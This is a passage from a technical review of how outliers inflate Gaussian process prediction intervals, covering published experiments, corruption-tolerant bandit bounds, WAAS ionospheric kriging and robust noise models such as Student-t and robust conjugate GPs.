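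The local GP follows the expected pattern, with widths growing by factors of 2.0, 4.3 and 10. Its intervals on corrupted data are between 6.4 and 7.8 wide, wider than an interval based only on the overall variance of the training data. The doubled values raise that variance from 1 to 1.3, which gives a width of about 4.5. The local GP's results on clean data at smoothness 1.0 are inconsistent. The median error of 0.365 is larger than the half-width of 0.35, so about half of the test values should lie outside their intervals, but the reported coverage is 0.905.

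The paper's text and tables also give different coverages for MuyGPs. In a plotted example, Mukangango and colleagues report that the average interval grows from about 0.55 to about 2.25 when the training data contain outliers. They write that approximately 95% of the test points lie inside the intervals, "as expected", but in the same passage they call the intervals excessively large. The tables give coverages of 98.5% to 99.9% for the same method.

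The example uses a larger test set than the tables, which may explain why its widths match none of the rows. It also compares each error with the full length of the interval rather than half of it, so it is a poor guide to coverage. The tables deserve more weight because they average 100 repetitions, and the width, error and coverage in the MuyGPs rows are consistent with one another.

### Ozone readings and a drug assay

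The same study includes a test on real measurements, the daily ozone levels at 15 monitoring sites in Los Angeles. Mukangango and colleagues kept only the summer months, which left 1,799 readings, and predicted ozone from temperature and wind speed. The high readings already in the data were too mild to affect the standard fit much, so the researchers replaced 10% of the training values with extreme ones.

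Corrupting the training data increased the median interval width of the standard MuyGPs fit from 0.115 to 4.95, a factor of 43, and its RMSE from 0.034 to 0.54, a factor of 16. Coverage rose from 0.917 to 0.98, or from about 3 points below the nominal level to 3 points above it. Coverage alone is a very weak indicator of how much width has changed, because it cannot exceed 1.

The ozone test is weaker than the simulation in one respect, because the experimenters replaced some real observations with artificial outliers and chose their size. A larger replacement value would have widened the intervals more, so the factor of 43 applies only to this particular corruption of this data set.

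In *Outlier-Robust Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, Rooijakkers, Rønneberg and colleagues (2025) modelled how well cancer cells survive different doses of the drug navitoclax. They used a multi-output GP, which predicts several correlated quantities together. Evaporation or contamination can cause bad readings in such assays, and one naturally occurring outlier lifted the predicted curve above the observed values and widened the interval around it. In a multi-output model, an outlier in one cell line can also affect the predictions for others that correlate with it.

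### Three shifted readings among forty

A much smaller experiment by De Boi and Van Soom shows how far from the bad readings the widening can reach. They used 40 readings of a cubic function between −1 and 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, and raised the three readings nearest to x = −0.1 by 0.4, or eight noise standard deviations. They then tested the model on 200 new noisy readings between 0.3 and 0.9, where every training reading was good, and repeated this with 20 random data sets.

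With three shifted readings in the training data, the fitted noise variance rose to 0.0098, and coverage in the test region was 1.00. The noise alone gave the interval a half-width of 0.194, compared with 0.098 for the true noise. Removing only those three readings and refitting the noise brought its variance back to 0.0026 and coverage to 0.94.

Three errors of 0.4 among 40 readings add 3 × 0.16/40 = 0.012 to the average squared error, and under the simple rule the noise variance should rise by about that much. The fitted variance rose by 0.0073, about 60% of that, and the fitted curve absorbed the rest of the error.

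De Boi and Van Soom ran two further versions of the experiment. In one, four readings near x = 0.2 are all 0.3 too high. The other uses the partly oscillating function described earlier, and its readings are all correct. The table gives the results in the test region, including the mean squared error (MSE) of the predicted curve.

| Experiment | Fitted noise variance | Coverage | MSE of the curve |
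| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three readings shifted | 0.0098 | 1.00 | 0.00088 |
| The same, shifted readings removed | 0.0026 | 0.94 | 0.00056 |
| Four neighbouring readings shifted | 0.0083 | 0.98 | 0.00293 |
| The same, shifted readings removed | 0.0023 | 0.94 | 0.00039 |
| Fast oscillation on one side | 0.222 | 1.00 | 0.00536 |
| The same, oscillating part removed | 0.0025 | 0.93 | 0.00055 |

With three shifted readings, the predicted curve stayed accurate in the test region. Its RMSE was 0.03, less than the noise, so almost all of the extra interval width there was unnecessary. On the doubled surfaces, the predictions were also less accurate, but here the noise term could account for most of the misfit.

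The oscillating function produces the same coverage of 1.00 without any corrupted data, and its half-width from noise alone is 0.92, more than nine times the correct value. Coverage near 100% in a region of good data is therefore a sign of misfit somewhere in the training set, but bad readings may not be the cause.

The four neighbouring corrupted readings more than tripled the fitted noise variance, which by itself would put coverage above 99.9%. Coverage was only 98% because they also moved the fitted curve, giving it an RMSE of 0.054, slightly more than the true noise standard deviation. Adding the curve's mean squared error to the true noise variance gives a typical deviation of 0.074 between new readings and the curve. The interval's half-width of 0.179 then covers about 98.5% of new readings, close to the measured figure.

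The accuracy figures are rough because they come from only 20 data sets. The MSE with the three shifted readings had a standard deviation of 0.00102 across data sets, larger than its mean, so the difference between 0.00088 and 0.00056 is weak evidence that the curve changed. The rise in coverage is much more consistent across data sets, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

### A block of outliers that the curve follows

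The simulation in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* gave the opposite result. Each run draws a function from a GP on the range from −2 to 2, with a length scale between 0.5 and 1.0 and noise equal to 15% of the signal standard deviation. It then shifts every training reading in one region 0.4 wide by one signal standard deviation (nearly seven noise standard deviations), all in the same direction. The region is a tenth of the range, so the shift affects about a tenth of the training readings. The test values are not shifted. The share of bad readings and the size of their errors are similar to those on the doubled surfaces.

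The ordinary GP followed the shifted readings, and its overconfidence grew as the data set went from 100 to 400 points. The experiment's score is the negative log predictive density, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to each test value. Lower is better, and both intervals that miss and intervals that are needlessly wide raise the score. The score does not measure coverage directly, but coverage can be calculated for a simple case in which the curve follows the shifted readings completely and the fitted noise is correct. Inside the block, the interval is then centred one signal standard deviation from the truth, with a half-width of 0.29 signal standard deviations, so it contains almost no clean test values. Outside the block it contains 95% of them, which makes overall coverage about 86%.

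The same case shows how much worse this failure is on the density score. A clean test value inside the block lies 6.7 noise standard deviations from the centre of the interval and adds 22 to the score, which averages out to 2.2 per test value over the whole test set. If the curve had instead ignored the block and the noise variance had absorbed all of the error, the variance would have been 5.4 times too large, adding only 0.44 per test value. These figures are idealised, since a real fit would partly follow the block and partly inflate the noise variance.

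### Shared errors and independent errors

In both studies of shifted readings, the bad values were neighbours that agreed with one another, yet the interval widened in one and stayed narrow in the other. One difference is the room the curve had to bend. For a squared exponential kernel, following a smooth bump of height d with the shape exp(−x²/2b²) lowers the log prior probability of the curve by

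(d²/2s²) × b² / (ℓ√(2b² − ℓ²))

When d is one signal standard deviation, the penalty is 0.5 log units for a bump as wide as the length scale (b = ℓ) and 0.8 for one with b = 0.75ℓ. The penalty grows without limit as b falls to 0.71ℓ, and below that a curve can follow the bump only approximately. In De Boi and Van Soom's experiment, three readings spanning about 0.1 make a bump with b well under 0.1. The length scale had a lower limit of 0.2, so b had to be at least 0.14 for a curve to follow the bump exactly.

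A block 0.4 wide has b of roughly 0.2, so the curve can follow it only if the length scale falls below about 0.28. The true length scales in that simulation were between 0.5 and 1.0, so a GP that followed the block closely had probably shortened its length scale in the refit. With at least 70 training readings on a range of 4, the spacing is about 0.06 or less, so a length scale of 0.25 is still long enough to keep the prediction interval narrow between readings.

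Treating the block of bad readings as noise lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 0.85 for every reading in the data set. Shortening the length scale also lowers it, but the total reduction grows much more slowly with the number of readings. A GP may therefore treat the block as noise when it has little data and as part of the function when it has more. This fits the growing overconfidence reported in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*.

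A second version of the same simulation also disturbs one region, but it adds extra independent noise there, so the readings scatter on both sides of the function. In this version, the ordinary GP raised its noise variance across the whole range. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the main difference between the versions is whether the errors in that region are consistent with one another.

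Independent errors widen the interval even when they are spread thinly over the whole range. This happens on the doubled surfaces even though neighbouring errors there share a sign, because nine out of ten neighbours of a doubled value are correct and so differ from it. Typing errors and random transmission faults are usually independent. A sensor that drifts for an afternoon, or a batch of samples prepared with the wrong dilution, produces a run of similar errors. If the run is long compared with the distance over which the curve can turn, the interval near it is likely to be narrow and miss the true values, while coverage elsewhere can look normal.

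## The view that the wider interval is the correct answer

Mukangango and colleagues scored their intervals on clean test values, as did De Boi and Van Soom, and by that standard the intervals were much too wide. An analyst who accepts the width can object that clean values are the wrong test. A tenth of the training readings on the doubled surfaces were bad, and if the same faulty source produces the next readings, a tenth of those will be bad too. A more cautious defence is that overly wide intervals do less harm than overly narrow ones. At least two fields widen Gaussian process intervals on purpose for this reason.

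### Predicting the next reading from the same source

In the running example, the refitted noise standard deviation of 0.33 is the true standard deviation of the mixture of clean and corrupted errors. If the target is the next reading, corrupted or not, the fitted variance is correct. The table shows how intervals built from it perform on such readings, again assuming the model has learned the latent function exactly.

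| Nominal level | Half-width of the fitted interval | Share of readings inside | Half-width that would contain the nominal share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.54 | 94.1% | 0.23 |
| 95% | 0.65 | 94.8% | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.85 | 96.0% | 1.64 |

At the usual 95% level, the interval's coverage looks almost exactly right. Its coverage of contaminated readings also stays between 93.5% and 95.7% as the noise estimate from 100 readings varies over its usual range, 0.23 to 0.40.

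The wide model also does better on this target by the density score used earlier, where lower is better. A Gaussian with standard deviation 0.33 scores 0.31 per reading on the mixture, while one with the clean standard deviation of 0.1 scores 4.07 because it assigns almost no probability to the corrupted readings. On clean readings the narrow model does better, scoring −0.88 against −0.14 for the wide one. An analyst who is unsure which target applies therefore risks a much worse score with the narrow model.

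The wider interval can also be correct for the latent function. Where a hundred readings share one position, the GP's prediction is close to their plain average. Corrupted errors that are independent and equally likely to have either sign raise the standard deviation of that average from 0.01 to 0.033. If the analyst kept the noise at its clean value, the interval would have a half-width of 0.02 and contain the true function only 45% of the time. Refitting the noise increases the half-width to 0.065 and the coverage to 95%. The wider interval reflects a real loss of accuracy in the curve. A different method might produce a more accurate curve from the same data, but that is a reason to change the prediction as well as the interval.

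Sometimes the extreme values are what the analyst most wants to predict. In *Sparse Variational Contaminated Noise Gaussian Process Regression* (2024), Iong, McAnear and colleagues forecast disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field at twelve ground stations. These disturbances indicate currents that can damage power grids and pipelines. The records have long quiet periods and large spikes during geomagnetic storms. Trimming the points with the largest residuals would remove the storms, and Iong and colleagues warn against trimming outliers that come from real effects the model has missed.

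### What the match at 95% hides

The agreement at 95% is partly an accident of the contamination rate. With the same clean and corrupted error distributions, a refitted 95% interval contains 98.7% of readings when 1% are corrupted, 96.8% when 5% are, and 92.6% when 20% are. Its coverage matches the nominal 95% only when about 10% of readings are corrupted.

The other rows of the table show why. The mixture has a narrow centre and long tails, and a Gaussian with the same variance has neither. The fitted 90% interval is more than twice as wide as necessary, and the 99% interval is about half as wide as necessary. A GP whose noise is a mixture of two Gaussians, the model Iong and colleagues use, can represent both the centre and the tails.

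The 94.8% is also an average of two very different figures, since the interval contains practically every clean reading but only 48% of the corrupted ones. If faults occur at random moments, nobody can tell in advance which readings will be corrupted, and the average is a fair description. But if the corrupted tenth arrives together, as in a storm, the same interval contains practically everything for nine-tenths of the time and misses about half the readings during the storm. This may explain why Iong and colleagues remark that outliers make a Gaussian-noise GP's intervals overly confident, which seems to contradict the widening. A single width can be too large in quiet periods and too small in a storm, and the curve may also follow a run of spikes, as it did with the block of outliers.

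Even on the contaminated target, the intervals can be wider than the data justify. Suppose a tenth of the test values on the two smoother doubled surfaces had been doubled, as in the training set. The intervals had half-widths of about 1, and a doubled value misses the surface by an amount with standard deviation 1, so about 69% of the doubled values would have fallen inside. Overall coverage would have been about 97%, so changing the target removes most of the over-coverage on those surfaces but not all of it.

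### Widening as a safety margin

The ordinary GP interval tends to be too narrow even without outliers, because analysts plug estimated hyperparameters into a variance formula that treats them as known. According to Rivera, statisticians have long recognised that this understates the prediction error, especially with small samples or weak correlation. Extra width from outliers could offset this shortfall. However, Rivera's correction, designed to widen intervals when the assumed smoothness is wrong, can overcorrect when the model is right.

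A more developed version of the safety argument comes from work on sequential optimisation. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, consider a learner who repeatedly chooses an input and receives a noisy reading of an unknown function there, trying to choose inputs where the function is high. An adversary who knows the function may alter the readings, limited only by a corruption budget C on the total size of the alterations over all rounds.

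The standard method, GP-UCB, always picks the input with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the predicted mean plus β times the predictive standard deviation. Bogunovic and colleagues give an example in which the adversary lowers the readings near the true maximum by a third of its height until a budget of 3.5 runs out. GP-UCB stops sampling that region early and keeps sampling around a lower peak, so it never collects the clean readings that would correct the mistake.

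Their remedy is to enlarge the bound. In this setting the kernel and the assumed noise variance λ stay fixed, so corruption moves the mean and leaves the predictive standard deviation σ(x) unchanged. The size of the move has a limit, which follows from the formulas for the mean and variance. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the readings, with a column of weights w, and the predictive variance includes the term λ‖w‖² for noise passed on through those weights. Hence ‖w‖ is at most σ(x)/√λ. Alterations that total at most C can then shift the mean by at most Cσ(x)/√λ. Adding this to the ordinary bound gives

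|m(x) − f(x)| ≤ (β + C/√λ) σ(x)

Here m is the mean computed from the corrupted readings. With a suitable β, the inequality holds with a chosen high probability at every input and in every round, provided that f is not too irregular for the kernel. The learner's total shortfall relative to always choosing the best input is then bounded. For a fixed budget and a squared exponential kernel, the bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

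In the earlier example of eleven thermometers, one bad reading moved the prediction by 0.09 degrees. Applying the bound to this example with C = 1, λ = 0.01 and σ(x) = 0.030 gives an added term of 0.30. With β = 1.96, the half-width rises from 0.059 to 0.36, and the interval easily contains the true value. It is much wider than this error required because the bound has to hold for the worst arrangement of errors within the budget.

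The protection weakens the guarantee even when nobody corrupts a reading, because the upper bound on the shortfall still contains C. To limit this effect, Bogunovic and colleagues also run two versions of the algorithm side by side, using the slow, robust one with probability 1/C and a faster, less protected one the rest of the time. A later algorithm, from *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022), reduces the enlargement. It measures each chosen input many times and averages the results, so an adversary must use more of the budget to hide a value. With λ = 1, the extra multiplier falls from C to C√u/u_min, where u is the number of readings in a batch and u_min is the smallest number taken at any one input. For a batch of 100 readings split evenly between two inputs, the multiplier is C/5.

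### Satellite navigation

The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) corrects Global Positioning System signals for aircraft over North America. The largest error comes from the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles that delays the signals by an amount that changes with place and time. Ground stations measure the delay along scattered paths, and WAAS uses kriging to estimate it elsewhere. Each estimate has an error bound that the actual error must almost never exceed.

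Blanch (2003), in *Using Kriging to Bound Satellite Ranging Errors Due to the Ionosphere*, derived the wider interval for this use. Blanch models the ionospheric delay as a sloping plane plus a Gaussian random field. The field has a known covariance on a quiet day, and a disturbed ionosphere multiplies that covariance by an unknown factor u². Blanch seeks the smallest bound that the true error exceeds with probability at most 2.25 × 10⁻⁸, whatever u is. If u were known, the bound would be 5.59 predictive standard deviations.

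Since u is unknown, Blanch estimates it from the data with a chi-squared statistic. The calculation removes the plane from n measurements, rescales the remainder so that on a quiet day it consists of n − 3 independent values with variance 1, and adds up their squares. The sum, χ², grows in proportion to u². Blanch multiplies the quiet variance by αχ², where α is a constant that depends only on n and the required probability.

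When the instruments' own noise is negligible, the guarantee holds because u cancels out. The prediction error is u times the quiet standard deviation times a standard Gaussian variable X, and χ² is u² times a chi-squared variable Y, so the bound fails when |X| > 5.59√(αY). Choosing α therefore means replacing the Gaussian multiplier with one from Student's t distribution, which allows for a variance estimated from few values. With 30 measurements, the multiplier rises from 5.59 to about 7.8, so the bound is 39% wider than the quiet model's even when the residuals are exactly as large as that model predicts. The same correction would widen an ordinary 95% interval by only 5%.

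Instrument noise complicates this because it can mask a disturbance. *Measurement Noise versus Process Noise in Ionosphere Estimation for WAAS* (Blanch, Walter and Enge, 2003) compared two ways of using the χ² statistic. The version then in service used it only as a test. If the test failed, WAAS set the bounds to their maximum. If it passed, WAAS still widened them by a fixed factor in case a storm had gone unnoticed. The proposed replacement varied the factor with χ². In both versions, the chance of a dangerous error rose by orders of magnitude when noise was large and the calculation ignored it.

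A later variance formula, in Sparks, Blanch and Pandya (2010), *Estimation of Ionospheric Delay Using Kriging and Its Impact on WAAS Availability*, applies the factor only to the part of the variance that comes from the ionosphere, not to the part from measurement noise. Ovadia (2026), in *Covariance-Boosted Gaussian Processes for Spatiotemporal Irregularities*, gives the factor as χ² divided by a fixed lower limit, with a minimum of 1. Ionospheric models set that limit using a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰. With 27 degrees of freedom, the resulting factor widens a typical bound by about 80%.

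### Deliberate widening and refitting

The deliberate widening in WAAS resembles the accidental widening caused by outliers. When a GP has no noise term, the refitted signal variance is yᵀC⁻¹y/n, which is the same kind of sum of squares as χ², divided by the number of readings. In both cases the residuals determine the amount of widening, and one factor applies to every prediction made from the fit. Ovadia therefore calls the WAAS factor homogeneous, although WAAS limits the factor's reach by making a separate fit around each grid point.

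In Blanch's model a storm makes the whole field rougher, so large residuals at the stations are evidence of large errors between them. A large residual from a broken thermometer is not evidence about the temperature at the other end of the wall. The engineers separate these two kinds of outlier, whereas a refitted GP treats them the same way. According to *WAAS and the Ionosphere* (2026), each station has three receivers, and when the engineers prepare the historical storm data behind part of the bound, they discard values on which the receivers disagree by more than a set tolerance. Real disturbances still widen the bound.

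Refitting also lacks a stated failure probability. WAAS uses a multiplier of 5.33 where the requirement is one failure in ten million. Applying that multiplier to the refitted standard deviation of 0.33 in the running example would give a bound of 1.76, and about 0.8% of contaminated readings, or one in 130, would still fall outside it. The bound would have to be 4.9 to meet the requirement. So an interval that is 3.3 times too wide for clean readings can still be far too narrow for a safety task.

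The interval's width also depends on which outliers happened to fall in the training set. With 20 readings and a 10% contamination rate, there is a 12% chance that none is corrupted. The fitted interval is then close to the narrow one, and it contains only about 87% of later readings from the same source. WAAS has the same problem when a disturbance lies where no station measures it. During a storm in July 2000, the ionosphere looked quiet north of about 35 degrees latitude, and Blanch calculates that an estimate based on the quiet measurements alone could have been wrong by more than 15 metres over Florida. The χ² factor cannot correct for this because it uses only observed residuals, so WAAS adds a second variance term. *WAAS and the Ionosphere* describes this term as a table of the worst estimation errors in 25 years of data, arranged by how sparse and lopsided the nearby measurements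 are.

Refitting the noise variance and using a corruption-tolerant bound both widen the interval without moving its centre, but only the corruption-tolerant bound allows for the shift that outliers cause. Suppose ten of a hundred thermometers at one position read a degree too high. The prediction is then 0.1 degrees too high, and the refitted noise variance of about 0.10 gives the interval for the true temperature a half-width of only 0.062, so it misses the truth. With a budget of C = 10, the corruption-tolerant bound adds a full degree, which is ten times more than needed, and its interval contains the truth. Refitting would have been enough for eleven thermometers with one bad reading, where the half-width is 0.19 and the shift is 0.09. More data of the same quality narrows the refitted interval but leaves the shift unchanged, so the safety argument fails when there is a lot of data,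 which is when the analyst has most reason to feel confident.

### Where the case holds

The wide interval is a sound answer for predicting the next raw reading at a level near 95%, if the source's faults occur at random and at an unchanged rate. Even then, it may be too wide for flagging faulty readings as they arrive. The interval of ±0.65 would catch 52% of them and raise almost no false alarms. An interval of ±0.3, or three standard deviations of the noise in clean readings, would catch 76% and wrongly flag about one clean reading in 370.

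The argument for the wider interval fails when the faults will not recur. Typing errors in a digitised archive do not affect a modern sensor, and a simulation that stopped before converging does not change the quantity it was meant to compute. The refitted interval then allows for errors that future values will not contain. The argument also fails when the goal is to predict the temperature itself rather than the thermometer's reading. The interval for the latent function can accurately reflect the error in the standard GP's curve, but only if the bad readings err independently and in both directions.

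The size of a safety margin has to be based on a budget, a failure probability or a record of past extremes. Refitting provides none of these, so any protection it gives is a side effect of the outliers in one data set.

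## The view that the model should be made robust

In the running example, the refitted noise standard deviation is 0.33, which is too high for the clean readings (0.1) and too low for the corrupted ones (1). Supporters of robust models attribute the wide interval to a mistake in the model, which uses one Gaussian noise level for two processes. They usually have the clean target in mind, so a successful repair should give a noise estimate near 0.1 and an interval half-width near 0.196.

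Most of the proposed robust methods make the predicted curve more accurate in the tests published with them. Fewer of those tests evaluate the prediction interval, and at least one well-known method corrects the curve but leaves the noise estimate almost as inflated as before.

### Noise models with heavy tails

Kuss, Pfingsten and colleagues (2005), in *Approximate Inference for Robust Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of two, a narrow one for regular readings and a wide one for outliers. They regard the wide one as a backup for readings that the narrow one makes almost impossible, since analysts rarely know how their outliers arose. In the running example the mixture happens to be exactly right. If the model knows the latent function and both noise levels, the probability that a reading with error r is corrupted is

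1 / (1 + 90 exp(−49.5 r²))

The probability that a reading is an outlier is 7% for an error of 0.2, 49% for 0.3 and 97% for 0.4, so it rises steeply around three standard deviations of the clean noise.

The derivative of the log probability with respect to the error r measures how strongly a reading pulls the curve towards itself. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the pull is r/0.01, which is 20 for an error of 0.2 and 100 for an error of 1. With the mixture, the pull is 18.5 for an error of 0.2, 1.7 for 0.4 and 1 for an error of 1, so a reading with an error of 1 has about a hundredth of the influence it has under Gaussian noise.

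The mixture also gives an interval of ±0.196 for a clean reading, using the narrow component alone, and ±0.67 for the next reading, whether clean or an outlier, using both components. No other repair in this section gives both intervals as directly.

The drawback is that exact computation quickly becomes impractical. Each of N readings may be regular or corrupted, so the exact answer is a sum over 2ᴺ combinations, about a trillion for 40 readings. Kuss and colleagues approximated it with expectation propagation, which replaces each reading's non-Gaussian term with a Gaussian one and adjusts these terms in turn until the means and variances match those given by the exact terms. They also point out that the exact answer can have several peaks. If the readings form two plausible curves, it may be unclear which one consists of outliers, and a single interval around the average does not describe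 either curve.

The more popular choice is Student-t noise, which Neal had used with GPs by 1997 and Jylänki, Vanhatalo and Vehtari took up again in 2011. The t distribution has a scale s and a number of degrees of freedom ν, and smaller values of ν give heavier tails. The pull of a reading is

(ν + 1) r / (νs² + r²)

With ν = 4 and s = 0.1, the pull peaks at 12.5 for an error of 0.2, then falls to 4.8 for an error of 1 and 0.5 for an error of 10. Statisticians call this bounded influence. Under the Gaussian mixture, the pull eventually grows again, though at a hundredth of the Gaussian rate. The Student-t model has no closed-form posterior either, so analysts use approximations such as expectation propagation.

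A Student-t model has no separate component for clean readings, so its interval is too wide for them. Fitting the scale to the running example by maximum likelihood, with ν fixed at 4, gives s = 0.110 and a 95% interval for a new reading of ±0.31. With ν = 2 the interval is ±0.38. Both are much narrower than the refitted Gaussian's ±0.65, but they contain at least 99.7% of clean readings. They contain 92% to 93% of the mixture of clean and corrupted readings.

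Rooijakkers and colleagues found a related drawback of the Student-t model when predicting the heating and cooling loads of buildings. On data without added outliers, it had a density score of −0.57, where lower is better, while the ordinary multi-output GP scored −0.92. Intervals about twice as wide as they should be would explain the gap, although the Student-t predictions were also slightly less accurate. When they corrupted the data with uniformly distributed outliers, the Student-t model did better, scoring −0.46 against 1.26 for the ordinary one.

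### The widest intervals in the MuyGPs study

The results of Mukangango and colleagues are surprising if heavy tails moderate interval width. On the surfaces with a tenth of the training values doubled, their Student-t GP gave the widest intervals of any model, with full widths between 7.5 and 8.9, about twice that of an interval that ignores the data.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the model's predictions captured little of the surface. On corrupted data, its median predictive variance was between 0.77 and 0.89, close to the variance of the surface itself, and its root mean squared error was between 0.87 and 0.94. It was also inaccurate on clean data, where its error on the smoothest surface was 0.349, almost forty times the 0.009 of the standard MuyGPs fit. Two of its three errors on corrupted data match those of the conventional GP to three decimals, which could happen if both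 models made nearly constant predictions.

The other cause is the multiplier. The interval is 3.92 predictive standard deviations wide for every other model in the main results, which is correct for a Gaussian, but between 8.2 and 9.4 for the Student-t model. A t distribution with two degrees of freedom has a 95% range 8.6 scale units wide, so the software probably used quantiles from a distribution of about that shape. With the Gaussian multiplier, the intervals would have been 3.4 to 3.7 wide. These rows are evidence of a failed fit, which Mukangango and colleagues attribute partly to scalability, and we can learn little from them about Student-t noise in a model that works.

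Rooijakkers and colleagues analysed a drug assay in which a single natural outlier distorted one curve. They estimated the logarithm of the dose at which half the cells survive. The 95% interval was 0.25 wide with the ordinary model, 0.17 with their own robust model and 0.09 with the Student-t model. The Student-t interval does not overlap the ordinary one. Nobody knows the true dose, so it is unclear from this example whether the Student-t interval is correct or overconfident.

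### A separate variance for each suspect reading

A corrupted reading raises the shared noise variance because it has no variance of its own. Relevance pursuit, which Ament and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a sequential procedure to select individual readings and gives each one a variance of its own in addition to the shared one.

The arithmetic of the running example shows why selection is necessary. Suppose a reading lies r from a known curve and the shared standard deviation is σ. If r is larger than σ, the best total variance for that reading is r², and giving it that variance raises the log likelihood by

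½ (r²/σ² − 1 − log(r²/σ²))

With σ = 0.1, the gain is 47 for an error of 1, 2.9 for an error of 0.3 and 0.8 for an error of 0.2. It is positive for every reading more than one standard deviation from the curve, and nearly a third of clean readings are that far away. If all of them received their own variance, the shared standard deviation, estimated from the rest, would fall to 54% of its true value. More readings would then qualify, and the shared variance would shrink towards zero. The procedure therefore needs a penalty for each added variance or a limit on how many are added. With a penalty of three log units, only readings more than about 0.3 from the curve would get their own variance. The rest would give a shared standard deviation of 0.101 and a half-width of 0.198, almost exactly right.

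The published evidence on interval width is limited. Laplante, Altamirano and colleagues (2025) tested relevance pursuit in *Robust and Conjugate Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Processes*, using the Dow Jones index for a day in April 2013 when a false tweet from a hacked news account caused a brief crash. The method ignored the crash, as intended. They reported that it required several times as much computation as a standard GP.

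Majal and Chughtai give every reading a multiplier on its precision (the inverse of its noise variance). An ordinary reading has a multiplier of 1, and a smaller multiplier means a larger noise variance. The prior gives each reading an even chance of being ordinary or of having a multiplier drawn from a Gamma distribution. The algorithm then cycles through estimating the curve, the multipliers and the hyperparameters. At the starting settings of their experiments, a reading ten noise standard deviations from the curve keeps 2% of its weight, one at three standard deviations keeps 13%, and one at one standard deviation keeps 78%.

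Majal and Chughtai's interval is for the clean target, because it adds only the ordinary noise variance to the uncertainty of the curve. It therefore depends on how well the algorithm estimates this variance. The estimate is essentially the weighted sum of squared deviations divided by the number of readings. Since ordinary readings also lose some weight at the start, the estimate would be too low unless the multipliers' distribution adjusted in later rounds. The experiments cannot show whether the interval has the right width, because they compare methods by root mean squared error and do not report coverage. Majal and Chughtai varied the share of corrupted readings from 0 to 80%. On their synthetic data, their method was the most accurate at most levels, apart from a model that was given a list of the bad readings. With 1,000 training readings, the fit took 336 seconds, compared with 15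 for a standard GP, 124 for a Student-t model and 963 for a mixture model.

### Robust and conjugate Gaussian processes

Altamirano and colleagues wanted robustness without approximation. They kept the Gaussian noise model and replaced the likelihood with a loss function in which each reading carries a weight that falls with its distance from the prior mean m:

w = (σ/√2) (1 + (y − m)²/c²)^(−1/2)

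Because the loss is still quadratic in the latent function, the mean and variance keep their closed forms. The main change is that the reading y now has the noise variance

σ² (1 + (y − m)²/c²)

in place of σ². A reading at distance c from the prior mean has twice the usual variance, and one at distance 3c has ten times as much. The method also shifts each reading slightly, but in their illustration nearly all the robustness came from the noise term.

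One corrupted value can move the fit of a standard GP without limit. A proof shows that it can move the robust version's fit only by a bounded amount, however large the corruption, if the weights are bounded and the squared weight falls at least as fast as 1/|y|. The weight above satisfies both conditions.

Altamirano and colleagues set the constant c so that a chosen share of the readings, 5% by default, lies further than c from the prior mean. In the running example, if the prior mean equals the latent function, the default gives c = 0.67, and a reading with an error of 1 keeps 31% of its weight. If the analyst correctly guesses that 10% of the readings are contaminated, c falls to 0.23 and the same reading keeps 5% of its weight.

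Altamirano and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary GP, a Student-t GP and a mixture GP. They corrupted 10% of the readings in three ways: focused outliers form a cluster, asymmetric ones all lie below the curve, and uniform ones lie on both sides at random. The table gives the mean absolute prediction error on two of their four data sets.

| Data | Outliers | Ordinary GP | Robust conjugate GP | Student-t GP | Mixture GP |
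| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | None | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Synthetic | Focused | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Synthetic | Asymmetric | 1.14 | 0.63 | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| Synthetic | Uniform | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Boston housing | None | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Boston housing | Focused | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Boston housing | Asymmetric | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
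| Boston housing | Uniform | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The robust conjugate GP was the most accurate method on all four data sets with focused outliers, on two with asymmetric outliers and on one with uniform outliers. On clean data it matched the ordinary GP, while the mixture GP did much worse. On a data set of 768 buildings it took 4.6 seconds, against 3.8 for the ordinary GP and about 34 for the other two methods. However, the table covers only the accuracy of the fitted curve, not the intervals. The outliers that widen intervals are those scattered on both sides of the curve, and the method's record is weakest with those.

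A deeper problem is that the method's noise estimate counts every held-out reading equally. Altamirano and colleagues choose σ² and the kernel's hyperparameters by leave-one-out fitting, which predicts each held-out reading with the variance of the curve plus the plain σ². In the running example with the latent function known, this is the same sum as before, and it gives a noise variance of 0.109. The robust weights protect the curve from the corrupted tenth of the data, but the interval for a new reading is still ±0.65.

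When Altamirano and colleagues also used the leave-one-out score to choose c, c tended to increase to fit the extreme readings, which made the method less robust. Laplante and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, write that the 2024 study did not examine uncertainty and that the usual criterion undoes most of the gain in robustness. Rooijakkers and colleagues, who also include those three, report that the method's intervals are poorly calibrated after hyperparameter fitting.

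### Weighting the fit as well as the curve

Both follow-up papers also use the weights when fitting the hyperparameters. Rooijakkers and colleagues multiply each reading's leave-one-out score by its squared weight, rescaled so that the largest possible value is 1. If the latent function is known, the noise variance is then a weighted average of the squared errors. In the running example, this gives a standard deviation of 0.18 and a half-width of 0.35 with the default c of 0.67, and 0.11 and 0.22 with c = 0.23. Most of the excess width disappears if the analyst's guess at the contamination rate is about right.

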